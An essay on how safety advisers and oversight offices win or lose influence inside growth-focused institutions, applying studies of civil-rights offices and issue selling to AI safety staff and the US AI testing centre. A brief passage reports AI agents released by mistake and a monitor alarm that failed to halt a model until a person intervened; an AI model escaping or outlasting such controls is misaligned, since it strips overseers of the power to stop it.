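# How safety advocates work inside institutions committed to growth

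## Advisers who hold a minority view in institutions built for growth

Governments and companies often employ people to guard against harms that their own main work may cause. Planning departments have environmental officers, border agencies have civil-rights lawyers, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have safety researchers. Most of these people can only advise, and they need the cooperation of colleagues whose plans their advice may slow. Researchers in public administration, organisation studies and social psychology have long studied how such advisers win influence and why they lose it. Their findings are now relevant to AI because staff in this position do much of the work of preventing serious AI accidents.

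David Robinson held such a job at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its preparedness framework, which governs how the company handles severe dangers from new models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He then resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was failing to reach the level of care he thought necessary as it rushed from one launch to the next. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

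The job was hard because of how such work is arranged, and bad faith had little to do with it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". Someone writing a safety report for a launch works to a date that other people choose, and depends on those same people for the test results and time the report requires. Advisers who never object add little, but busy colleagues often learn to go around those who do. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, retells the essay, in which Robinson wrote that staff were too busy sprinting to consider large changes and concluded that the push for safety has to come from outside the company. He had just resigned, and OpenAI's account differs. But he had the kind of standing inside the firm that most advisers want,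 so his doubts about what it achieved deserve some weight.

Robinson was a minority adviser, someone inside an institution who advises on a concern that most of its leaders rank below the main mission. An adviser's colleagues may all agree that safety matters and still put the next release first. OpenAI is a pro-growth institution, meaning a government body or company that voters, ministers or investors judge mainly on economic growth, product releases or its lead over rivals.

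In AI, advisers who hold a minority view work in companies, government testing bodies and ministries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams, which test models and build safeguards, and policy teams, which deal with governments and help write internal rules. Government testing bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute and a US Commerce Department centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was called CAISSI by November 2026. Staff at these bodies may all care about safety, but they work within departments that exist largely to promote trade or innovation. In economic and technology ministries, a handful of officials may worry about the dangers of AI while their ministers compete for data centres and investment.

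Some minority advisers are also inside activists, employees who pursue a cause from within the institution. In *Green Inside Activism for Sustainable Development* (2018), Erik Hysing and Jan Olsson study public officials who hold green values, take part in the environmental movement and act strategically inside the administration to change its policies. For *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State*, Lee Ann Banaszak interviewed forty feminists who had worked inside the US government. She describes a 1967 newspaper photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the federal agency for equal employment. The caption did not mention that Eastwood was a government employee, as were many of the protest's organisers, who worked in places such as the Justice Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. Some helped plan the protests but stayed off the picket line because they feared their supervisors.

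Banaszak separates activists of this kind from allies, who help a movement only when it serves their own interests. By this distinction, a manager at an AI company who backs safety work because a scandal would hurt sales is an ally, and may stop when the danger of scandal passes. Many advisers are neither activists nor allies. They do safety work because it is their profession or because somebody assigned it to them.

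### Precarious values

The sociologist Philip Selznick wrote that sound leadership requires, among other things, "the defense of critical values". In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he described precarious values, which an organisation's leaders profess but everyday work will crowd out unless someone defends them. In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), a study of government units that advise but cannot decide, the law professor Margo Schlanger applies the idea of precarious values to constraints on an agency's mission. Her classic example is policing, where officers must prevent crime and keep order without infringing civil rights.

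Besharov and Khurana (2015), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, reconstruct the argument that an organisation can lose sight of its values without anyone opposing them. Every organisation has a technical job to do efficiently, and it also carries values that its members and the public attach to it. Technical demands arrive daily, and failure to meet them is obvious, as when a telephone company's phones can't make calls. Defining a purpose and holding to it takes hard thought and starts quarrels, so leaders put it off. In time they come to treat resources, stability or reputation as the goal.

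Selznick had studied an example at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build power and navigation works in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders chose to run the farm programme through local agencies, which seemed to them an administrative choice. This won them powerful supporters, and the corporation survived long enough to develop its electricity business. It also tied them to a relatively prosperous group of farmers, and the leaders ended up opposing conservation policies that had been part of the corporation's original purpose.

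He proposed sheltering the people who carry a precarious value from technical demands, because otherwise they come to think like everybody else. Besharov and Khurana give the example of American liberal arts colleges that merged admissions and financial aid into one office and tied aid decisions to enrolment and financial targets. Aid officers had traditionally protected equal access to education, and the merger undermined their independence.

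OpenAI made a roughly similar change in July 2026, merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Selznick's theory implies that safety would lose ground after such a merger. But researchers who share a manager with safety staff may also hear about a danger earlier, and an organisation chart alone cannot show which effect is larger.

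A sincere commitment to safety among an institution's leaders does not remove the problem either. Anthropic's founders made safety the company's stated purpose. Yet Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, wrote in a letter on leaving in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving, so the remark is better evidence of the strain than of any particular failure.

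### Why leaders hire such advisers, and what they hold back

Leaders create these posts for mixed reasons, including outside pressure. Banaszak notes that President Kennedy's commission on the status of women is usually explained by the importance of women voters to his election in 1960 and by Democrats' wish to avoid the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have antagonised their supporters in the labour movement. Sometimes the law requires the post, as when Congress provided for a civil-rights officer in the Department of Homeland Security. Some leaders are worried themselves, or at least say they are. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to keep AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing capacity, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Adrian Vermeule, reviewing Schlanger for *Jotwell* (2013), also mentions administrators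 and politicians who would like political credit for such an office but do not want it to have "real teeth".

It helps an adviser to know which of these motives is at work, because it affects how long the support will last. A statute is hard to repeal, though officials can underfund or reinterpret it. A chief executive's concern can turn out to be weaker than it seemed. Tech Brew reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety.

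Advisers seldom have the power to make others act on their advice. They usually have no veto. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), called its executives and board "the audience of my advice" when he resigned in 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024). That audience was free not to act. Advisers also lack a secure budget. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power, but the team received about 1 or 2 per cent, according to the *New Yorker*'s account in Tech Brew. Research on large models requires computing power, so the shortfall limited what the team could find out. Nor do advisers control the agenda. Other people decide which products to build, by when, and when to ask for a safety opinion. An adviser who first sees a plan a week before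 launch can ask for a warning label, but with a year's notice might have argued for a different product.

OpenAI's safety and security committee has final approval of safety decisions, 新智元 reports, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at the company, joined it in September 2026. He had warned of a serious near-term risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI. Staff lower down benefit from having a committee member who shares their worry, but they still have to get their case to him.

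### Exit, voice and loyalty

An adviser who loses an argument inside an institution has the basic choices that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers, members and citizens respond when a firm, an association or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change from within, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, influences which they choose. Loyal members put off leaving in the hope that they or somebody else can set things right, and that gives voice time to work.

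Managers listen more closely to people they might lose. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. Experienced AI researchers can find other work quickly, so an AI company can lose its most worried employees early in a dispute, leaving less worried staff to deal with the same problem.

Hirschman also saw that some organisations produce things that affect people even after they leave. Parents who move a child out of a bad state school still live in a society that the school helps to shape. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company still lives with whatever it builds. Such people have a reason to stay even as things get worse, and the reason can seem stronger the worse they expect things to get.

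An analysis in Lawfare argued that the departures of Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe from OpenAI in 2024 should be treated as a warning. If they believed that AI risk was deadly serious, they gave up perhaps the best chance to work on it by leaving. The argument has force, but it assumes that OpenAI really was the best place for that work and that the three judged the danger correctly. The analysis allows that they may have misjudged it. Resigning can also be a way of speaking out, as it was for Robinson, who published his complaint as he left.

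### The case for growth

People who put growth first have good reasons. Growth raises wages and pays for hospitals and pensions, and voters regularly elect governments that promise it, so an economics ministry official who pursues it is doing the job the public assigned. Delay can also do harm, since a useful medical tool that arrives a year late can't help the patients who needed it that year. Company leaders add that revenue pays for safety research, and that a firm that slows down alone may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. Selznick accepted a version of this argument. Organisations must survive to preserve their values, and he held that no leader can ignore the minimum conditions for survival. Robinson granted, in Bloomberg's report, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he complained that the consequences of each error are becoming more serious.

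Distrust of safety staff has reasonable grounds as well. When advisers ask to delay a launch, colleagues can measure the lost revenue but not the accidents the delay prevents. Colleagues may also wonder whom an adviser really works for. Eastwood picketed one federal agency while she worked for the federal government, and a minister could fairly object that nobody had elected her to do so. Hysing and Olsson take this objection seriously and examine how inside activism can be reconciled with democratic ideals.

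This distrust can lead an institution to abolish its advisers' offices. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed three of its oversight offices, apparently firing 300 people, and a spokeswoman said that such offices often act as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". An essay in Democracy Journal argued that Congress had created the civil-rights office precisely to slow operations that threatened people's rights. Both sides agreed that the office caused delay, but they disagreed over whether the delay was a service or an obstruction, which the facts alone cannot settle.

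### Access, decisions and risk

People who argue about whether inside advocacy works are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the adviser gained access, others whether a decision changed, and others whether the risk fell. Access is weak evidence that a decision changed, and a changed decision is weak evidence that the risk fell.

Access is the easiest to observe, because it leaves a record of titles, meetings and memos. Brundage had access to OpenAI's executives and board, and told them what he thought the company needed to do. He then left, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Obsolete reports one commentator's inference that nobody had been listening, but Brundage also wrote that he had done much of what he set out to do. His access is consistent with both accounts.

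It is hard to show that advice changed a decision, because leaders seldom record what they would have done without it. Advisers may claim credit for a choice that managers had already made. But as Vermeule points out, officials who know that an adviser can alert outsiders may drop a bad plan before anyone objects, so the adviser's greatest successes go unrecorded. Announcements are also unreliable evidence of influence, as the superalignment team found when the promised computing power did not arrive.

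It is hardest to show that an adviser has lowered risk. After OpenAI let a group of AI agents loose by mistake in the summer of 2026, it tightened its safeguards. According to 新智元's retelling of Robinson's essay, they soon failed again when a monitor raised the alarm but the system did not shut the model down, and a person stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Even a precaution that works may move the risk elsewhere if a rival releases what one company holds back. Because disasters are rare, a year without one is the most likely result whether or not the adviser's work helped.

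## Offices that advise without the power to decide

An adviser's influence often ends when the adviser leaves, so governments that want it to last set up an office. Schlanger, who ran the civil-rights office at the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011, calls such offices "Offices of Goodness", where "goodness" stands for whatever value the office defends.

### Why legislatures create them

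Schlanger points out that a legislature that wants an agency to respect such a value could instead use supervision and incentives to spread concern for the value through the whole workforce, or give an outside body that already cares about it more say in the agency's affairs. But a small office inside the agency is easier for everyone to accept, because changing the habits of thousands of border officers is slow and agencies resist outsiders who hold real powers.

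Congress often creates such an office in the same law that expands the powers its staff will watch. Sinnar's *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* traces this pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001, drawing on interviews with more than forty officials, congressional staff and public-interest lawyers. The Patriot Act gave the federal government new powers of detention and surveillance, and also required the Justice Department's inspector general to look into civil-rights complaints. The 2002 law that merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security also created the department's civil-rights officer. Such provisions often helped win votes for the rest of the law.

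Presidents and agencies have also set up offices on their own initiative, often to keep Congress or a court from imposing something stricter. The FBI created a compliance office after an audit of its demands for customer records angered Congress. President Obama announced a civil-liberties officer for the National Security Agency (NSA) after Edward Snowden leaked details of its surveillance in 2013.

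An office created as part of a bargain may have less support than it seems to, because legislators who needed it to justify their votes can lose interest once the law has passed. Its mandate also tends to reflect both sides of the deal. Congress told the oversight board it created in 2004 to see that counterterrorism was "balanced" with privacy and liberty, whereas the 1957 law that set up a civil-rights commission was for "securing and protecting" civil rights.

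### Tools without authority

Schlanger lists nine tools that such an office may have. Its staff can join the working groups that draft a policy, and colleagues may have to clear certain documents with them. They can give advice and run training. Once a programme is running, they can review it and investigate complaints about it. They can also meet the communities it affects, write documents that others can cite, and report to Congress.

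In a Jotwell review, Vermeule attributes much of the effect to the scarcity of attention. Busy officials can consider only a few things at a meeting, and they may neglect a value simply because nobody thinks of it. Someone whose job is to raise it corrects that with little effort. Vermeule thinks the results can be surprisingly large, but he limits the claim to cases of neglect. Officials who already know about a harm and have decided to accept it are unlikely to change course because a colleague reminds them.

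To influence some officials, an advisory office needs something to trade. Schlanger, in *Infiltrate the NSA*, points to public endorsement. Agency heads like to be able to say that their civil-rights staff approved a programme, so the staff can ask for changes in return. The staff can also warn legislators or advocacy groups. Both methods depend on publicity, so they were of little use to the NSA's new civil-liberties office, which dealt mostly with secret programmes. AI safety staff face the same difficulty when they work on models their company has not announced.

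### Irrelevance and capture

In Schlanger's account, one of the two ways such offices tend to fail is by becoming irrelevant. Colleagues stop inviting the staff to meetings, drop them from distribution lists, or hear them out and carry on as before. The danger is greatest when advisers raise concerns that go beyond what the law requires. The NSA already had hundreds of compliance staff to check that it obeyed statutes and court orders, and everyone there accepted that an agency must follow its rules. The civil-liberties office had a director and six others. Its distinctive job was to ask whether a lawful programme justified the loss of privacy, and no rule obliged anyone to act on the answer.

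Other offices are still included in discussions but gradually adopt the views of the people they work with, which is capture by colleagues. Staff want the approval of people they see every day, and those who hope for a later job elsewhere in the agency have a reason to be agreeable.

To keep these offices from becoming irrelevant, Schlanger wants them to have formal rights of access, including advance notice of policy changes, a chance to comment, and written assessments of the risks to privacy. Colleagues can't accuse staff of meddling for requesting what the office's mandate guarantees. To prevent capture, she recommends hiring from advocacy groups and sending staff to outside events where people will ask them hard questions. She puts most hope in career paths, because staff can risk annoying their colleagues if enough jobs elsewhere require a record of defending civil liberties.

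These remedies are hard to combine because each extra meeting gives the staff another chance to object but also more colleagues to please. The NSA office also had trouble hiring outsiders, because security clearances take many months. By the time Schlanger wrote, its director, Rebecca Richards, had brought in five people from within the NSA and one privacy expert from outside. Schlanger concludes that influence and commitment both need support from outside the agency, whether from Congress, the White House, courts, other agencies or advocacy groups.

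### The civil-rights office at Homeland Security

The department's civil-rights office had most of the formal protections that this theory recommends. Congress first told the officer to review allegations of abuse and profiling by the department's own employees. In 2004 it also told the officer to advise on policy and oversee the department's compliance with civil-rights law. A third law, in 2007, required the department to give the officer information, resources and staff, advance notice of proposed changes, and a place in discussions of new programmes. By 2014 the office had 104 employees and an annual budget of just over $20 million.

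The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) struggled. Its first officer, Dan Sutherland, concentrated on disability rights and on relations with Muslim and Arab communities. In 2009, fourteen civil-rights and community groups complained that the office had made no meaningful effort on issues such as ethnic profiling and terrorist watchlists. Michael Jackson, a former deputy secretary, dismissed the office, saying it "doesn't have a line responsibility for anything at DHS".

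Schlanger took over in 2010 and tried to build credibility by taking moderate positions and avoiding conflict. Some former staff told Sinnar that this went too far. They said the border and immigration agencies ignored recommendations and stalled on complaints, and that Schlanger was too reluctant to take these disputes to the secretary. Schlanger has written that such appeals use up a great deal of political capital. The appeals might not have achieved much anyway, since the secretary's own staff had trouble controlling those agencies.

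The dispute over laptop searches shows how an office can take part fully in a decision and change little. Border officers claimed the right to search travellers' electronic devices without suspicion, and civil-liberties groups and some members of Congress objected. The department asked the office to assess the practice. The office's 2011 assessment led to procedural changes, such as having officers record why they had searched a device. But the office advised against requiring suspicion because it could be "operationally harmful", and its only evidence was one sentence about success stories the staff had heard. The public saw the assessment a year and a half later, and only after a freedom-of-information request. Schlanger defends the recommendations, while Sinnar discloses that she had co-written a report criticising such searches, so neither is a neutral judge. But Sinnar's complaint that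 the staff never tested the security claim is valid whichever policy was right.

One likely cause was a lack of expertise. None of the office's first three heads had worked on national security, and former staff said law-enforcement colleagues respected them less for it. An adviser who cannot judge whether a programme works has to accept the host institution's estimate of its benefits and can argue only about its drawbacks. Safety advisers who lack the technical knowledge to question a company's claims about its model are in a similar position.

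The office did change some things. Schlanger, in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, credits it with a key role in improving policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention and systems to help people who speak little English. Its staff also raised the alarm, inside the government and then outside it, when the first Trump administration separated families at the border without recording where the relatives were. Schlanger once directed the office, though these examples cover periods when other people ran it.

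It is harder to tell how much the office helped end a registration scheme that had imposed extra scrutiny on immigrants from 25 mostly Muslim countries. The department suspended the scheme in 2011, and the office reported that the views it had passed on from community groups "significantly contributed" to the suspension. But senior officials had been considering ending the scheme since 2006, newer data systems had made it redundant, and many groups had campaigned against it.

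The office gained its strongest power over security matters after losing an argument. In 2009 its staff objected to an intelligence bulletin on right-wing extremism, but the department issued it anyway. Congressional Republicans were furious when they found out. The department then told the office to review its intelligence reports for threats to free speech, and the staff checked thousands of them. Few advisers can count on powerful politicians sharing their objection, but this episode supports Schlanger's view that outside pressure matters more than formal rank.

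The office also showed signs of capture. It had begun meeting Muslim, Arab and South Asian communities to hear their complaints about counterterrorism. From 2010 it also used these meetings to talk about terrorist recruitment, and it trained police to understand radicalisation. It later took credit for a media campaign against extremism in Pakistan. Schlanger told Congress in 2010 that fighting extremism was not the main reason for the outreach, and she extended the regular meetings to Latino and East Asian groups. Sinnar still sees the office drifting from protecting rights towards serving security, and warns that this could deepen distrust among the people most at risk of abuse. Some staff found the security work worthwhile in itself, and Sutherland went on to lead the National Counterterrorism Center's global work on extremism.

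### Reviewers who can go to Congress

Sinnar compared the office with two bodies that have more independence. The Justice Department's inspector general investigates the department from within, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a separate agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The table gives their positions in 2015, when she wrote.

| | Homeland Security civil-rights office | Justice Department inspector general | Oversight board |
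|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirms its leaders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from removal | None in statute | President must first give Congress reasons | Six-year terms |
| White House clears testimony to Congress | Yes | No | No |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Can subpoena documents from outside government | Can ask the attorney general for a subpoena |

Sinnar argues that reviewers with this kind of independence are better placed to change policy, because they can alter the political pressures on an agency's leaders. For several years the FBI used "exigent letters" of doubtful legality to get customer records from phone companies, and it stopped after the inspector general exposed the practice. The oversight board's critical report on the NSA's mass collection of phone records probably added to the pressure on President Obama, who had defended the programme for nine months before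 he agreed to reform it. Judges cited the inspector general's criticisms of terrorist watchlists in cases that ended with the government promising people on the no-fly list a better way to contest being on it.

Sinnar also disagrees with Schlanger's theory. Outside allies can help an advisory office, but Sinnar does not see how the office gains leverage over officials who believe security requires a policy and do not want to revisit it. Its staff may need permission to send a report to Congress, so they can hardly threaten to go public. They also need their colleagues' trust, which they earn partly by defending the agency in public. Sinnar expects such advisers to win small adjustments and help an agency follow rules it has already accepted.

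Sinnar acknowledges that the comparison is biased, since reviewers' successes are public and advisers' often are not. Reviewers usually arrive after the harm has begun, and they depend on the public or the courts caring about it. They also have trouble inside government. The inspector general's reviews of individual rights slowed in the 2010s, and the office blamed the department for delays in handing over information. The oversight board struggled to agree on basic questions, and two Republican members defended the security agencies on several of them.

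For AI, this suggests that a testing body that publishes its findings can do things an in-house adviser cannot. Advisers still have an advantage before a model is released, when changes are easiest to make and a reviewer has nothing to expose yet.

### The dismissals of 2025

When the Trump administration closed Homeland Security's three oversight offices in 2025, it sent dismissal notices to their entire staff but did not ask Congress to repeal the laws behind the civil-rights office. According to Schlanger, the administration argued that because these laws refer to an "Officer" for civil rights, they do not require an office with a staff. She calls this nonsense, since one person could not do the work the laws assign. The argument would let a department keep the post without doing that work.

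Schlanger also describes Project 2025's plan for what might remain of the office. The policy programme, which conservative groups prepared for a second Trump term, proposed limiting the officer to telling complainants where to file and moving the post into the department's legal office. Border and immigration agencies would investigate complaints against themselves. Advice from within the legal office might count as privileged, so the department could try to withhold it from Congress and the public. Schlanger thinks this would break the law, which requires the officer to tell Congress what advice the office gave and how the department responded.

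In the 2007 law, Congress had anticipated that a hostile department might deny the office resources or shut it out, but the law could not make the department's leaders want to obey. Schlanger had never claimed that such an office could stop leaders determined to carry out a decision.

### The US AI testing centre in 2026

The US AI testing centre is in a formally weaker position. The Biden administration created it inside the Commerce Department without its own founding statute, and leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. According to the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the centre is allocated $10 million a year. That is about half of what the Homeland Security office had a decade earlier.

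In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns to direct the centre and fired him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

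The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

Meanwhile the government was making large decisions about AI safety, apparently without giving the centre much of a role. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, and did not list the centre among the participating federal bodies. The centre's staff may have given private advice on either matter, but its apparent absence looks much like the exclusion from meetings that Schlanger describes.

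In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear the White House could politicise judgments about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope being closer to the president will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

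Schlanger had weighed a similar question when President Obama named civil-liberties officials in the White House. She thought they could be valuable allies for the NSA's adviser. But she saw that an agency adviser could hardly take a firmer position than the White House on any issue that reached it, so the benefit would depend on who was president. President Trump has taken an outwardly hands-off approach to AI safety. In September he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. If that is the White House's position, being close to it may limit what the centre's staff can recommend.

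An informal arrangement is also a poor substitute for a mandate. Morton Halperin, who served on the National Security Council staff in the 1990s, told Schlanger that an official's arguments carry legitimacy when the official can say "that's my role in the bureaucracy". Staff who report informally cannot say that, and the White House can stop listening to them without announcing anything. The hopeful view is harder to believe because, by November, the centre had not gained a larger budget, a permanent director or permission to publish again.

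Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because its legal origins were similar. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament. ABC News reports that the American centre's budget is about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Yet the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. The larger budget lets the British institute employ its own experts rather than rely on developers' claims about what their models can do. A government with few such companies of its own may also find scrutiny politically easier. The British institute's weakness is that later ministers can shrink or close it without legislation.

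### What makes an office last

A statute helps an advisory office, mainly because supporters can cite the law when officials fail to do what it promised, but it does not ensure that posts are filled or that anyone cooperates. Congress created the privacy oversight board in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007, but slow nominations and confirmations kept it from working for years. Presidents have little reason to fill oversight posts quickly, since the people they appoint might write critical reports.

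An advisory office needs people outside it to defend its budget. Congress often gave the Homeland Security office more money than the department had requested, but the office's head could not openly ask for it because executive branch officials must support the president's budget in public. Inspectors general have a partial way around this, because the president's budget must include their objection if they conclude that the proposed sum would seriously hamper their work.

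Outside supporters are most useful when they have their own reasons to speak up. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support, which is welcome but awkward, since the centre tests OpenAI's models. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body modelled on American brokers' self-regulatory body. It could do much of the centre's work and might weaken the case for funding a government tester. Supporters also respond to how an office behaves. Civil-rights groups were natural defenders of the Homeland Security office, but some had complained for years that it did too little and had opposed the extremism work it took on. An office that gives way to its parent institution can have fewer defenders when that institution turns against it.

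A leader's backing works fastest but is the least reliable, because a secretary or a president can give an adviser access in an afternoon and a successor can end it as quickly. Public work gives an office some protection from such changes. The US traffic-safety agency sets standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so car buyers would notice if the results stopped appearing. When the AI testing centre stopped publishing, some members of Congress noticed, but few members of the public had relied on its reports.

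## Arguing for a value in the institution's own terms

An adviser with no statute to cite and no outside supporters can still argue, and experienced colleagues usually recommend appealing to what leaders already care about. For example, a planning officer who wants to save a wetland might say little about its birds and a lot about flood damage. Defending a value by saying that it serves growth, profit or competitiveness is called business-case framing.

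The method has four steps. The officer picks a goal that leaders already hold, here keeping down the cost of floods. She links her concern to that goal by pointing out that the wetland soaks up water that would otherwise reach houses. She supplies evidence in the form leaders prefer, perhaps an estimate of the repair bills the town would save. Finally, usually without saying so, she accepts their test of success. If an engineer later shows that a concrete wall would hold back the water more cheaply, her argument supports the wall.

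### How concerns reach senior managers

In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), the organisation scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out a theory of issue selling, which means getting senior managers to pay attention to a concern. Senior managers are as short of attention as the busy officials Vermeule described, and middle managers often notice a problem first, so what reaches the top depends partly on which problems middle managers choose to push. They have to decide how to describe the problem, whether to attach it to another that already has attention, whether to raise it alone or with colleagues, and whether to do so in a meeting or in private. Each attempt puts their standing at risk. This helps explain the appeal of business-case framing, since an official who talks about flood costs looks like a sound colleague even if the bid fails.

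In Dutton, Ashford and colleagues' *Reading the wind* (1997), middle managers most often named a top management willing to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good moment to raise an issue. *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) analysed 82 accounts of issue selling, which came from 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers stressed packaging, timing and involving other people. Many tied their issue to a goal such as profitability and presented it like a business plan. These accounts are good evidence of what insiders believe works, but the managers could have been wrong about why they succeeded.

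### Money, morals and mission

Scott Sonenshein found that employees who talk about social responsibility at work tend to play up its economic side and play down its moral side, especially with people who have higher status or little interest in the subject (reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2007). *The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which Sonenshein co-wrote, tested whether those employees were right to favor the economic case. It compared economic with moral language in three field surveys and an experiment.

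*Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, from Michigan Ross, describes a survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom had raised a social issue, such as poverty or the environment, with management. Those who had done so reported the most success when they used moral language and also showed that the issue fitted the organisation's mission. A second survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, asked the employees which arguments they had used and the managers how persuasive the employees had been. Moral language that fitted the mission was again associated with more time, money and attention for the issue, while economic language alone and moral language alone did less well.

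Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* uses a campaign for clean drinking water to illustrate fit, since managers at a water utility will join it more readily than managers at a paper mill. The researchers traced the effect to the guilt managers expected to feel if they did nothing, not to inspiration. Mayer warned that a moral appeal without that fit may backfire by reminding managers how far the issue is from their business.

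An experiment described by Michigan Ross had a different result. In it, 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. They found the economic argument more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suggested that they may have answered as they thought managers ought to, with the bottom line in mind, though real managers may feel the same pressure. The surveys also have a weakness, because employees may save moral language for bosses they already know to be sympathetic. Mayer (2016) had earlier summarized five studies as showing that the business case had no effect. Together, the results suggest that economic language is less reliable than employees assume, but they do not show that moral language causes success.

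The finding about fit is the most useful one for a minority adviser. An institution's own terms include its professed mission as well as its finances. A precarious value, as Selznick defines it, is one that leaders already profess, so an adviser can often quote their words back to them without claiming that the value makes money.

Tests with real firms also count against relying on financial arguments. In 2018 and 2019, callers phoned 851 small and medium-sized Swiss firms to offer free advice on cutting their environmental impact. Researchers randomly assigned each firm one of four scripts, which stressed either money or the environment, and either a gain or a missed opportunity. Between about 10 and 12.5 per cent of firms signed up under each script, and the differences could be due to chance, according to NRP 73's *Not Only for the Money* (2023), a brief from a Swiss national research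 programme. In Canada, Christopher Luederitz and Animesh Animesh ran Facebook advertisements inviting small businesses to a sustainability website. McGill Delve's *Convince small businesses to go green by appealing to their better nature* reports that advertisements about helping others or achieving something did 55 per cent better, measured by clicks, than those about money.

Both experiments involved only small requests. An owner who accepts free advice for the environment's sake may still refuse to pay for a new boiler. In *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices*, Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021) tested support for measures that cost money. They recruited 210 professionals from 19 countries and gave one group the business case for sustainability, another an argument from responsibility, and a third no argument. Everyone then judged an imaginary company's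 possible investments, which varied in cost, environmental benefit and gain in reputation.

In an experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability*, people given a business case were no keener on investments that would pay than people given an argument from responsibility. When investments were costly and would bring no gain in reputation, the business-case group's support fell much further than that of the other groups. The researchers suspect that talk of profit crowds out other motives. The sample was small and the company imaginary, but a minority adviser is most needed for decisions about costly measures like these, because measures that pay for themselves have other supporters.

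An adviser can also use an audience's moral language instead of its financial language. In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported that American conservatives took more interest in protecting the environment when the message appealed to patriotism and loyalty. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) ran a preregistered replication of that study and stress the technique's limits in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*.

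### What the argument tells the people it is meant to help

Leaders repeat an adviser's business case in public, where the people it concerns can read it. Georgeac and Rattan (2023) studied the effect on those people in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*. They first used an algorithm to classify what 410 of the largest American companies wrote about diversity. In *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, they report that about 78 per cent said diversity improved performance and fewer than 5 per cent said it was fair.

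They then ran five online experiments, in which people read a company's statement and said whether they would feel they belonged there and want to join. Among 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, the business case lowered the expected sense of belonging compared with the fairness case. It did the same among women seeking jobs in science and engineering, in experiments with 371 and 509 people, and among African American students, in experiments with 480 and 1,019. Men seeking jobs in science and engineering showed no such effect, and results for majority groups varied across experiments.

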